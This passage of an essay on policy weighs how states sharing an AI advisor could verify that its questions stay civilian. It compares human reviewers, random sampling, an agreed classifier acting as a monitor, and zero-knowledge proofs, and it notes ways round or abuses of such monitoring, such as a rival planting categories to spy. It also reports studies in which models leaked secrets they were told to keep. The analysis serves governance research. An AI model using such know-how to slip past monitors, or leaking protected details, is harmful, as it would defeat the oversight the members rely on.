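Others are more hopeful. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI development could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. His conditions include affordable ways to inspect hardware without compromising privacy or security.

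These hopes are more plausible for hardware than for questions. A monitor might learn that a training run exceeded its computing limit without learning what the model was for. Similarly, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. A monitor checking a civilian-only rule would have no such separate measurement, because whether a reactor question is civilian depends on the details the asker wants to hide.

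### Who would read the questions?

Checking would reveal the most if the members let one another's officials read everything. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes close to this. Its technical body would pass all the information it collected, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each could check compliance for itself. If a shared advisor were checked the same way, the two strongest members could judge every question without trusting anyone, but smaller members would have to show them everything.

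If neutral reviewers, perhaps from countries outside the project, checked the questions, fewer people would learn the secrets. The reviewers could work in a guarded building, keep no notes and report only whether a question passed. The asker would have to trust them not to talk, and Daley warns that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". The other members would have to trust verdicts on questions they hadn't seen. If those members asked for reasons, the reviewers would have to reveal part of the question or give an explanation too vague to justify the verdict.

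Reviewers could limit the exposure by reading only a random sample. Suppose a member asks 10,000 questions a year, 50 of them forbidden, and a reviewer always recognises a forbidden question. Reading 1 per cent of the questions would give a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one forbidden question (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 6 per cent, or 600 questions, of which only about three would be forbidden. At that rate, a member that needed only one forbidden answer would still have a 94 per cent chance of escaping notice.

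A machine could read every question and report only "allowed" or "refused" to the members. It would make mistakes, as current classifiers do, but no official would have to see the text. The members would need to agree on its software, prevent anyone from secretly changing it, and control who wrote its categories. Otherwise, a rival could add a category for quiet submarine pumps and spy on other members by checking how many questions were refused under it.

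A machine that explained its verdicts would reveal more about the askers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers asked language models to write stories without revealing a secret. For four of the models, a guesser choosing between two possible secrets was right 70 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Claude Opus 4.6, told to keep "lighthouse" secret, wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens above the Atlantic.

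This kind of slip is more likely in stories than in official verdicts. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tested something closer to a reviewer's job, in which eleven models had to limit how precisely they disclosed personal details. They exceeded the limit in about 10 per cent of the cases where they could have, most often when the task itself called for the restricted information. Explaining why a question is military very likely calls for restricted information too.

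Developers can reduce the leaks. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes training models to give each reader only as much detail as that reader is cleared to see. The training worked better than instructions alone, though the tests used synthetic and adapted data and relied on AI judges. The members could use such a model to give reviewers a summary of each question. But if the summary left out the one detail that distinguished a submarine from an icebreaker, the reviewers would be little better off than the American laboratories that saw only the titles of nuclear projects.

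### Checking a question without opening it

A more ambitious approach would let the members verify the machine's work without seeing what it read. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the fuller version of the draft scheme for rival states, proposes sending a record of a country's AI work to a sealed auditing environment, which would disclose only limited information. The design relies on repeating computations and cross-checking the results. The design would switch to *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, if they become practical for this purpose.

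For a shared advisor, such a proof might show that the agreed classifier had processed a question and labeled it civilian. The other members would learn that the asker had followed the procedure and almost nothing about the question. This is probably the closest a civilian-only rule could come to Daley's filterability, but the proof wouldn't show that the label was correct. Daley makes a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can't settle how much risk a government should accept or who should judge unclear evidence.

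The number and timing of questions could also reveal information. A hundred questions in one night from a health ministry might suggest an outbreak, even if the text of the questions stayed sealed. To hide such patterns, the members could have each government send a fixed number of questions a day, using dummy questions to fill any gaps, though these would take up some of the advisor's time.

Disputes would be harder to keep sealed. Suppose the classifier refuses a government's question about what its neighbour would concede in a border negotiation. If the government appeals, somebody has to read the question. If the neighbour also owns a share of the advisor, it will want a say in the appeal, but a judge from that country would learn the asker's bargaining position. If the members exclude the neighbour, it has to accept a ruling on a question it can't see, though it may lose territory as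 a result. Even telling the neighbour that there was an appeal about border talks would reveal that the other government was preparing for them.
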